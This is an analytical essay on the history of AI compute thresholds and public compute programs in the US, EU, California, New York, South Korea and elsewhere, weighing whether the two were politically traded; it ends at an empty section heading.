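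The order then carried out the task force's plan. Section 5.2 gave the NSF director 90 days to launch a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". Other agencies had 45 days to list the computing power, data and expertise they could contribute, with the benefits and risks of including each. The director also had to look for private contributions. By October 2023 NAIRR had a broad group of supporters, a statute and a finished plan, and needed only someone to start it. The White House was writing a long order on AI and had good reason to start it without a bargain.

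The order's statement of policy also promises to address the risk that dominant firms would use chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage their competitors, an aim that fits badly with a deal with large companies. The passage is about competition in general and doesn't mention NAIRR, but officials who thought this way would more likely have seen wider access to compute as a check on the largest AI companies than as a concession to them.

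### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

The threshold has a much shorter public history, and most of it involves the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that manages several research centers for the federal government. In April 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, advised a Senate subcommittee to have companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government broad powers over private companies for national defense.

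Matheny's examples were 10^27 bit operations for a training run, 1,000 AI chips for a cluster and 100 billion parameters for a model. If one FLOP on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the training-run figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the threshold that the order later set.

The exact number appeared in September, when another RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott (2023), told a different Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that security duties could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott also wanted the government to know about clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and their operators to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them.

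None of Alstott's six proposals concerned public compute, and two were about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Matheny hadn't asked for public compute either. The closest request in Matheny's testimony was for research money to develop controls built into AI chips and better ways of testing AI systems for safety.

The order followed Alstott's testimony by six weeks. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding a detailed explanation of RAND's role in the drafting (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The letter is partisan and largely about alleged censorship, but readers can check this claim against the order and the testimony.

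The claim is partly right, since the order includes the 10^26 threshold, the reports on large clusters and the DNA screening. But Alstott had asked for independent risk assessments before training, more tests during it, and a way to hold back models that weren't safe enough. The order only required companies to report the results of their own tests and describe their security measures.

If AI companies won a concession in those six weeks, it was therefore more likely to be lighter duties than NAIRR, as in California. Even this is speculative, because the White House may never have considered requiring more than reports. A legal power to demand information suits a reporting duty much better than a licensing system.

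The threshold probably also had sympathizers in the White House. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy there before joining RAND. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, recalled in an interview published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that as a professor he had argued that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. Alstott had worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had helped set up the NAIRR task force. Someone there could easily have had both the threshold and public compute in mind, but neither Matheny nor Alstott connects the two in his testimony.

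The finished order doesn't connect them either. Dougall and Ostrowski's (2024) section-by-section review, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, places the reporting duties in section 4, on safety and security, and the NAIRR pilot in section 5, on innovation and competition. Only the reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, and neither provision refers to the other.

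The Commerce Department and NSF both had 90 days, the shortest period for the order's main tasks, so the White House evidently wanted quick results from each. But a delay at one agency would have had no legal effect on the other, and a supporter of NAIRR who disliked the reporting rules could have kept fighting them without losing anything.

### Who could have blocked the order

Nobody outside the executive branch had to consent to the order or could stop the president from signing it. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards. The Defense Production Act allowed the president to demand reports without a new law. Companies could lobby beforehand and sue afterward, and a later Congress or president could undo the order.

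Earlier in 2023, the leading developers had also promised the White House that they would build safety mechanisms into their work, and the order built on those promises. A government that already has voluntary commitments from the main companies has less need to offer them something in return for accepting a reporting rule.

Boak and O'Brien also described significant pressure from the president's own side. Labor and civil rights groups wanted the order to deal with harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union, which met with the White House, wanted it to hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". Such groups can cause political trouble for a Democratic president even without a veto. The order has whole sections on workers and on civil rights, and any concession to a dissatisfied ally would probably be there.

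A second account of the drafting, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), describes a less formal channel, in which former President Barack Obama talked to AI executives, advocacy groups, leading academics and members of Congress, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Inside the government, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the work on national security. The academics had the most to gain from NAIRR, and some may well have asked for it. But they could not have blocked the threshold, and there is no sign that they wanted to.

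Neither account mentions NAIRR. The omission is only weak evidence against a trade, because a reporter summarizing such a broad order could easily leave out a small research program.

In January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacked the use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The NAIRR pilot opened that same month. If the industry had accepted the reporting requirement in exchange for NAIRR, it should have stopped resisting at about this point. However, an individual company could have privately accepted the requirement while its trade association kept fighting it.

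The large companies also wanted other things more than public computing. Buchanan recalled in December 2024 that the industry kept asking for uniform rules, so that it wouldn't have to meet 50 standards in the United States and 193 around the world. That September, senior White House officials had met the heads of AI, chip, data center and utility companies to discuss delays to new data centers, and officials had been helping with permits. Buchanan's interviewer put the 2025 spending plans of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon for data centers and energy at $300 billion. A government pilot for academic researchers could hardly have been much of an inducement to companies building on that scale. These remarks describe 2024, but nothing suggests that the same companies were short of research computing a year earlier.

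A trade among officials is harder to rule out. The Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and on October 26 the president and his aides reviewed the final text for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. An adviser who thought the reporting duties too heavy might have accepted them because the order also helped researchers. Such bargains are common when several departments have to agree on a document, and the press rarely reports them.

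A historian looking for evidence of a trade would need the successive drafts of the executive order and the agencies' comments on them. A full answer from RAND to Cruz's questions would help explain the threshold. Presidential records generally open to public requests five years after an administration ends, so requests for these records could begin in January 2030.

The current evidence that a political trade was made in Washington is very weak. A deal with the industry or with Congress is unlikely, since neither could stop the order and the industry's lobbyists kept fighting it. A deal among officials is possible, but only because nobody has published the papers that would rule it out.

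### Brussels before the December agreement

The EU offered start-ups computing power before the fight over the threshold began. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's supercomputers. In November the Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge, a prize that gave start-ups money and supercomputer time.

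The offer followed the Commission's practice of announcing rules and support together, which began before the AI Act contained a compute threshold. In 2020 the Commission published a plan for "an ecosystem of excellence and trust", and when it proposed the Act in April 2021 it also presented a plan with the member states to strengthen investment. This is better evidence for a single policy than anything in the American record, though it concerns how the Commission presented its work and not how the parts fit together.

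The opposition became organized on November 18, two months after von der Leyen's speech, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper about foundation models, large models that other companies adapt for many uses. The three governments didn't want the Act to regulate these models at all, according to *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

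They proposed a code of conduct instead of binding rules. Developers would publish data sheets with technical information about their models, the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and developers would face penalties only after repeated breaches. None of the reported demands concerned supercomputers or money.

The paper caused a serious problem, because the Parliament, the member states (acting as the Council) and the Commission had to negotiate the Act's final text in three-way talks called a trilogue. The Parliament insisted on rules for foundation models. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, had said three days before the paper that leaving the matter to later decisions was "not the desired scenario".

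Public compute would have made more sense as compensation in Brussels than in Washington. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* later reported that France and Germany had wanted to protect their national champions. The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both start-ups of the kind von der Leyen had promised to help. The European companies that governments feared the Act would hurt would have benefited from public compute, whereas the companies that had to report in the United States already had access to enormous data centers.

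### The December agreement

The last round of the trilogue took more than 37 hours, from December 6 to 8. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the question of foundation models within the first 22 hours, and that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would face strict duties, and developers of other models would mainly have to be transparent about their documentation and training data. The codes of conduct remained, but only as a way for companies to show they were following the law.

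The governments did better on the second day, when the subject was security. The Parliament had wanted a complete ban on using AI to identify people remotely in real time, for example with facial recognition cameras, but it accepted exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks and for finding victims and people suspected of certain serious crimes. The agreement also exempted military uses.

The Parliament wanted the rules on models, and the governments wanted freedom for their police. Each could have refused the whole text, and the final agreement included both concessions. This looks much more like a political exchange than anything to do with supercomputers. Agence Europe didn't report that either concession was made in return for the other, and a long negotiation usually leaves each side with something. But the two sides clearly had things to offer each other without bringing in public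 compute.

The threshold itself protected European companies, at least for a while. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a December 7 draft that automatically classified any model above 10^25 FLOP as systemic. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), thought that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models were above that line. He wanted a threshold of 10^24, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. Every model he named came from an American company. The draft also exempted most openly published models from many of the ordinary duties.

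A high threshold might therefore have been the real concession to Paris and Berlin. But on December 10, the German AI Association complained in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the negotiators had tightened the compute criterion in the final round. If so, the governments' late pressure had not moved the threshold in their favor, although the result was still comfortable for their companies.

The association represents more than 400 start-ups and other small firms, and its statement comes closest to asking for a public compute program to accompany the threshold. It objected to compute as a measure of risk because models were getting smaller and needed less hardware. It also regretted that the negotiators had not included an EU-wide commitment to fund AI research and development. Its president, Jörg Bienert, added that regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under official supervision,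 would not be enough to bring those products to market.

The association opposed the threshold and wanted public money, which the December agreement hadn't provided. But it asked for research funding in general and didn't mention computing power. It also had no vote, so its influence depended on whether the German government took up its case.

Hacker made a similar complaint, although he wanted more regulation and thought the threshold was too lenient. He wrote that the negotiators should have paired the deal with billions of euros for computing power, chips and keeping skilled people in Europe. By then, two days after the agreement, von der Leyen's offer was nearly three months old, and evidently neither critic considered it enough.

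Their statements make it unlikely that a compute program was part of the bargain on December 8. Both came before the full text was public, so they don't rule out a private promise to a government.

### From the January package to the February vote

The agreement still needed the approval of the member states, and in January 2024 France and Germany were arguing for lighter rules on the most powerful models. On January 24 the Commission published its innovation package. Under it, EuroHPC would buy, upgrade and run supercomputers built for AI, and the new AI factories would give start-ups privileged access to them and help with programming and testing. Further measures for generative AI were supposed to bring in about 4 billion euros of public and private investment by 2027.

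On January 30 the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the Act. His party, the liberal FDP, had dropped its objections. On February 2 the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

The order of events fits a trade. German companies asked for public money in December, the Commission offered computing power and investment in January, and six days later the German government dropped its objections. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, promised that the AI factories would enable start-ups "to develop the most advanced AI models". A government worried about Aleph Alpha or Mistral would have welcomed that promise.

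The governments could also have credibly threatened to block the AI Act. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% and needed one more state. Austria, which had its own concerns about data protection, could have been the fourth.

Germany's decision made that threat much weaker. France, Italy and Austria together had only about 30% of the EU's population and would have needed another large country, such as Spain or Poland. If the Commission used the AI factories to win any country's support, it was most likely Germany's, because Germany's change of position mattered most.

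But the rest of the evidence for such a trade is thin. Agence Europe mentioned no concession that persuaded the FDP, on compute or anything else. The Commission presented the package as fulfilling von der Leyen's September promise. Officials usually need more than a few weeks to prepare an amendment to an EU regulation, so the work had probably begun before the December agreement, and perhaps before the three governments wrote their paper.

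The two measures also had no legal tie. When the ambassadors voted on the AI Act, the AI factories were only a proposal, which the Parliament still had to consider and the governments would decide on separately in the Council. The governments could have rejected the Act and still received the supercomputers, or approved it and lost them in a later dispute. Because the member states fund EuroHPC jointly with the EU, they would also have paid part of the cost of any supercomputers they received in exchange for their votes.

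The package also set up the AI Office, which was tied to the threshold, so the same announcement created the regulator and offered help to companies it might one day regulate. This is good evidence that the Commission wanted people to see the regulation and the help as one policy. It is much weaker evidence of a deal, since the Commission didn't need the governments' consent to set up an office within its own administration.

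#### What France obtained

France held out longest. Agence Europe reported that France changed its position, following Germany, after securing regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk. France also obtained a passage on business secrecy in the Act's preamble, which future implementing decisions would have to take into account. Both terms concern the duties themselves. Regular updates could keep French companies below the threshold as models grew, and protection for business secrets would limit what those companies had to reveal about their training data.

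An official at the French finance ministry said that "the French position has become favourable because we have been heard". France probably accepted the threshold in return for assurances about how the Commission would apply it. Such assurances would be a real concession, but not an offer of public compute.

How much France gained is less certain. The December 7 draft already required developers to publish summaries of their training data "without prejudice of trade secrets" and allowed later updates to the criteria for designating systemic models. The definition of a systemic model didn't change between December and February. France seems to have obtained firmer wording for provisions it already largely had. One of Agence Europe's sources expected France to watch closely when the Commission drafted the later decisions.

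Such modest gains are a rather weak explanation for France giving up months of resistance. Germany's departure is a better one, because France could then no longer easily assemble a blocking group and had good reason to settle for what it could get and call the result a success. A promise of supercomputers could also have helped to persuade France, but nobody on the French side is reported to have mentioned one. France openly showed interest in one part of the January package, the AI Office, and announced after the vote that it would like to host the office, or at least some of it.

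#### The declaration

The unanimous vote came with a declaration. A source told Agence Europe that the declaration allowed "some of us to have our wishes met again" and helped to balance rights against obligations. Agence Europe's report does not give the declaration's wording or name the governments whose wishes it met.

This declaration could change the assessment more than any other document. If it mentions computing power or support for European developers, that would show that at least one government wanted the subject on record when it accepted the threshold. Combined with the January package, this would come close to a political exchange. If the declaration covers only updates to the threshold, business secrecy and the burden on companies, it would confirm that the governments had traded one part of the rules for another.

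So far, the evidence that the EU traded public compute for the threshold is weak, though stronger than in the American case. Some governments could have blocked the Act, some companies would have benefited from the machines, and the offer was well timed. But no government is known to have asked for the offer, and no known term made either measure conditional on the other. Apart from the declaration, the most useful records would be the instructions that Berlin and Paris sent to their ambassadors in January 2024 and the Commission's correspondence with both capitals while it was preparing the AI factories. The German records matter most, because public reports explain what France received but explain almost nothing about why Germany changed its mind.

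## Laws that contain both halves, and countries with only one

The records that might show a bargain in Washington or Brussels are still closed. California and South Korea, however, each put a compute threshold and public compute into one statute, so anyone can read how the two provisions are connected. Almost nothing in California's statute connects them.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds the compute threshold to the Business and Professions Code, CalCompute to the Government Code, and whistleblower protections to the Labor Code.

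The 10^26 threshold applies only to foundation models, which under the act must have broad training data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would therefore probably fall outside the law, however much compute its training used. The 2023 US order, by contrast, set a lower threshold for such models.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a safety standard for models to meet.

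The framework deals with catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

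The act gives CalCompute's planning consortium 14 unpaid members. Four come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, three represent labor organizations and three represent public-interest groups. Their plan must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources and propose how to choose which users and projects get computing time. The consortium dissolves when it delivers the plan.

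CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. A program built entirely on companies' cloud credits wouldn't qualify. The AI Now Institute feared NAIRR would resemble such a program. If the university hosted the cluster, it could still accept private donations.

The whole CalCompute section depends on the legislature first appropriating money, but the threshold does not. The Government Operations Agency, which would house the consortium, estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The committee could not estimate the cost of running the cluster afterward, but warned that it might be significant for the university.

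In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, reported that the consortium still had no members because the legislature hadn't funded it. In August, the plan's entry in California's register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing. The plan is due by January 1, 2027.

The bill's sponsors had treated the funding condition as a selling point. In August 2025, Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, and its two co-sponsors wrote to the chair of the Appropriations Committee, arguing that CalCompute added no cost to the state because it depended on a later appropriation (Encode, 2025). That was a sensible argument to make to a committee that blocks expensive bills, but it also meant asking for the public cluster on terms that let the state adopt it without paying for it.

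Another clause makes the halves even more independent. If a court strikes down one part of SB 53, the rest stays in force wherever it can work alone. The act also yields to any federal law that overrides it, so a federal ban on state AI rules could remove the threshold and leave CalCompute in place. A binding trade would have needed a clause that cancelled both halves if either was struck down or overridden.

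The closest link between the two halves is a shared deadline. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, must submit the CalCompute plan to the legislature by the same date. But the department's instructions don't mention public compute, and the consortium's don't mention the threshold. The consortium doesn't have to review larger projects more strictly or set aside computing time for testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

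### Why California combined them

The combination came from Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The expert working group that Newsom then convened supplied much of the new bill's regulatory half. In its letter, Encode matches the group's recommendations one by one to the rules on safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblowers. It introduces CalCompute separately and cites no recommendation for it.

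People involved in the bill gave different reasons for including the cluster. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in April that innovation happens when bright people "have the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds". This linked the cluster to whistleblower protections, which were then the bill's only other subject. Wiener also said that the cluster would support research into deploying large models safely.

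The committee's staff were more concerned with the gap between universities and companies. They cited a *Washington Post* report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 AI chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. According to the same report, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, and academics produced three.

By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had connected that gap to safety. The committee argued that universities usually study whether new technologies are safe, but can't do so for AI if they lack the computing power. It said CalCompute would let them do research that would "inform and protect the public". This is the best official argument for treating the two halves as one policy.

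The law doesn't reserve any computing for that purpose. It directs the consortium to foster research and innovation that benefits the public and to expand access to computing. Both a group testing frontier models for dangerous behavior and a start-up building a wildfire forecast would qualify.

Encode and its co-sponsors put more weight on access, describing the bill as combining "a low-burden transparency and reporting regime with a public compute cluster" for researchers and start-ups. The announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), listed CalCompute under "Innovation", with "Transparency" and "Safety" among the other headings. It also used the name CalCompute for the planning consortium and omitted the funding condition.

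All of these people presented the two halves as compatible, and none described one as a concession made to get the other. The changes to the bill are better evidence of whether it was.

| Version of SB 53 (2025) | Developers covered | Main duties | Recorded industry position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | Anyone who trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing | Protect whistleblowers | No opposition received |
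| July 8 | More than 10^26 operations | Also publish safety protocols and model reports; report incidents | Two groups opposed; others opposed unless amended |
| July 17 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Also undergo yearly audits from 2030 | Business groups still opposed |
| September 5 | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Audits dropped; disclosures simplified | Five groups opposed; four opposed unless amended |

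CalCompute was in every version of the bill and hardly changed. The March version already included the 14-member consortium, the report due in January 2027 and the condition about funding. The duties, by contrast, grew in July and shrank in September. If someone had been bargaining over public compute, the CalCompute section would probably have changed too, perhaps to add a larger cluster or a guaranteed budget.

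The bill's title changed to match its duties. In July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering it, the bill was called "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". By September it was called "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

The governor's working group didn't publish its final report until June, which is an ordinary reason for adding its recommendations to the bill in July. Wiener could also have used the bill's easy passage through the Senate to carry the more controversial threshold into the Assembly. The Senate had approved the bill 37 to 0 before the July amendments, when it contained a popular computing project and whistleblower rules that nobody had formally opposed. Even if Wiener planned this, the opponents of the threshold gained nothing from it.

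The Assembly committee printed long extracts from a joint letter by three opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The three groups objected to the revenue test, the reporting of internal risk assessments, the whistleblower rules and the treatment of companies that modify other developers' models. In those extracts, they neither asked for public compute nor complained about it.

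Anthropic, the only frontier developer listed in support, also gave reasons unrelated to CalCompute. It wrote that the bill would legally require practices that it and its competitors already followed, so that no company could gain an advantage by disclosing less. A company that already wants the rules doesn't need a compute program as an incentive to support them.

CalCompute may still have won the bill some support. The University of California, the preferred host, wasn't on the list of supporters in April but had joined it by September. Several labor organizations had also signed on, and the consortium reserves three seats for labor. The labor groups may have had other reasons, since unions often support whistleblower laws. Still, the most plausible political use of the public half in California was to give more groups a stake in the bill, which falls well short of a trade with the companies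 above the threshold.

The trade associations argued that the heaviest duties shouldn't depend on revenue, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and possibly risky model. Removing the revenue test would have put small developers that reached the frontier under the same rules as Google, and these might include start-ups of the kind CalCompute is meant to help. The legislature kept the test but acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

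### New York

New York started its public compute program without a compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the program, Empire AI, in January 2024, more than a year before legislators introduced the RAISE Act. California's sponsors used Empire AI as a precedent for CalCompute, the public half of their own package. Encode's letter described CalCompute as mirroring the cluster "already being established in New York".

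According to the New York State Senate's text, the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research.

Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that legislators change it. In her approval memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had first proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*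 (2025) reported. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she signed it a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, which gave New York and California a reason to present matching rules.

Hochul, who could veto the bill, wanted a narrower law, while the legislators wanted a stronger one than California's. They negotiated, and each side got part of what it wanted. The reported terms all concerned the duties on developers. The main link between Empire AI and the RAISE Act was Hochul, who had launched Empire AI, signed the act, and could present both as parts of her AI record.

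The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the 2025 article. It dropped the spending test for a large developer and adopted California's revenue test of $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. This changed who has the heaviest duties. For example, a young company may have raised billions from investors, spent $300 million training a model above 10^26 operations, and earned only $20 million last year. It was a large developer under the 2025 text but is now an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties. An established company with $10 billion in revenue that trained its only such model for $70 million was not a large developer under the 2025 text but is one now.

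The 2025 text also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output and can inherit many of its abilities with a fraction of the training compute. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final definition depends only on the 10^26 operations. It would therefore exclude a distilled model below that level, which a university with a modest allocation of public computing could easily produce.

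Much of the new text comes from California's SB 53. One finding in the New York State Senate's amendment, about the need for developers to take due care, differs from a finding in SB 53 by only one conjunction. But New York copied only the threshold provisions and not the public compute provisions. The headings of the new article run from definitions to rulemaking, and none covers public compute.

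New York already had a cluster, so it did not need CalCompute's planning committee. Still, its copying of the California rules is good evidence that the threshold works as legislation without a public compute program. Nobody is reported to have objected that those rules made sense only together with CalCompute.

The final act exempts Empire AI and, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, universities doing academic research. This creates a legal connection between the threshold and the public program that California lacks, and it is a small sign that someone drafting the threshold law had the public program in mind. But the exemption keeps the two apart, whereas under the one-policy view they would work together. If Empire AI trained a model above the threshold, the act would not require it to publish anything.

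SB 53 doesn't exempt universities. The University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so if it trained a model above 10^26 operations on CalCompute, it might count as a large frontier developer, assuming a court would treat a public university as a "person" under the act. This is a remote possibility, but the California law is arguably the more coherent of the two on this point, since it would apply the same standard to public and private models.

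### South Korea

The AI Basic Act is mainly a law to promote the AI industry. Its full title puts the development of AI before the creation of trust. One chapter of fourteen articles covers technology and industry, including training data, help for small firms, testing facilities and data centers. Only about half a dozen articles put duties on companies, and just one of them, Article 32, depends on training compute. The science ministry has described its approach as promotion with the minimum necessary regulation.

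Counting articles is a crude way to weigh a law, because one enforceable duty can cost a company more than it gains from a dozen promises of support. Promotion still dominates the act's treatment of the largest models, because Article 32 contains few duties and its two further tests narrow them even more. Promotion dominates less clearly for what the act calls high-impact AI, such as systems used in medicine or hiring, because those duties apply regardless of how much computing went into the system.

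Article 32 of the act leaves the amount of computation to a presidential decree, so the number 10^26 doesn't appear in the act itself. The government settled the decree only shortly before the act took effect in January 2026. The cabinet can therefore change the threshold without the legislature's approval. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, and legislators have to pass it.

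This arrangement fits poorly with the idea of a trade. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, more than a year before the decree setting the threshold was final. A legislator who wanted public compute in return for accepting the threshold would not have known how high it would be, or whether it would cover several Korean companies or none.

In 2025, before the act took effect, the government also began securing its pool of AI chips with a supplementary budget. Article 25 gives the state a legal basis for supporting data centers, but the ministry could already buy computing power without it.

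South Korea meets one condition of a coherent policy, because its science ministry both allocates the government's chips and receives the risk reports that Article 32 requires. The same officials could, for example, ask for a safety plan before giving a project a very large allocation. But a ministry judged by the success of the AI industry may also be reluctant to impose requirements on it.

Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, have criticized the act for doing too little for people harmed by AI systems. It has no list of banned practices like the one in the EU's AI Act, and the groups consider its remedies weak. Start-ups have complained that terms such as "high-impact" are too vague to plan around. Both criticisms are mostly about how companies use AI. The compute threshold, which hardly any Korean developer expects to cross, has not been the main dispute,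 so there was little opposition to it that public compute could have helped overcome.

### Public compute without a threshold

The United Kingdom, Canada and India all fund computing power for researchers or start-ups. By the end of 2025, none had enacted a law that imposed duties on developers based on the amount of compute used in training.

Britain came closest to having both. Its AI Research Resource gives scientists access to public supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised a law covering the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and the supercomputers went ahead without one. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the public supercomputers.

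Britain thus made a working connection between public compute and safety without a compute threshold. California's committee described such a connection, but SB 53 left it out. The institute has no legal right to information, so a company can decline to tell it about a training run, whereas a large developer in California has to send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments.

Canada's government launched a strategy to expand the country's computing power in December 2024 and continued it after its AI bill failed. The bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated high-impact systems, mainly according to their use, but it died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. It didn't set a compute threshold, so the parallel is rough, but the case shows again that a public compute program can keep its support without accompanying regulation.

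India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The program subsidizes chips that start-ups and researchers rent from private providers. Government guidelines of November 2025 recommended relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a new AI law. India has therefore helped its own companies train large models without setting a compute threshold at which they would have to give the government a safety report.

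These countries show that public compute can start and continue without a threshold. They are less useful for deciding whether a government should have both. Canada and India have few developers near 10^26 operations, so a threshold would have given them little to regulate. Britain is a better test because Google DeepMind is based in London.

Every government with a threshold has also had some kind of public compute program, though often an older one. This is probably because governments rich enough and interested enough in AI to write a threshold had already begun paying for computers, as New York and the EU had. It could also mean that thresholds need public compute to pass.

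California is now the closest case to a compute threshold without a public compute program. Its threshold rules have applied to developers since January 2026, but the CalCompute consortium had not met by that May. Developers must follow the rules even though CalCompute is unfunded. Researchers in the state can still apply for public computing through federal programs.

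## What the thresholds did in practice

The American threshold lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made it a regular requirement. The EU's regulator has strong powers to enforce its threshold, but since those powers began in August 2026 it has mainly used them to ask companies questions. California's duties are less than a year old, New York's begin in January 2027, and South Korea isn't issuing fines yet. Much of what developers report stays confidential, so the public record is limited.

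### What American developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, the security of their training runs and model weights, and the results of red-team tests.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to include results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself only if they had run such tests.

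The lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23 operations. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, not just AI companies, had to report its location and computing power. This applied to clusters housed in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the period, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of about that size in Memphis in 2024.

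No model released while the order was in force is known to have crossed the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

But the order also covered training runs that were under way or planned. Outside analysts estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, and the company finished the main training run in early January 2025, when the order still applied. xAI should therefore have told the government about the run beforehand. It released the model on February 17, four weeks after the order ended.

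On a plain reading, the biological limit applied to at least one released model. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That was ten times the biological limit but a hundredth of the general threshold.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of companies that year. The answers are not public, because the act generally keeps information collected this way confidential. It is clear that the government asked and that some training runs qualified, but not which companies answered or whether any official acted on the answers.

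### The unfinished rule and the revocation

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from any company that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have applied to large clusters. The bureau raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left out the separate threshold for biological models. It expected no more than 15 companies to have to report.

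The bureau hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of his predecessor's orders. That order didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the same law to restart the reports, but without a final rule nothing kept them going in the meantime.

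### Classified tests in place of a number

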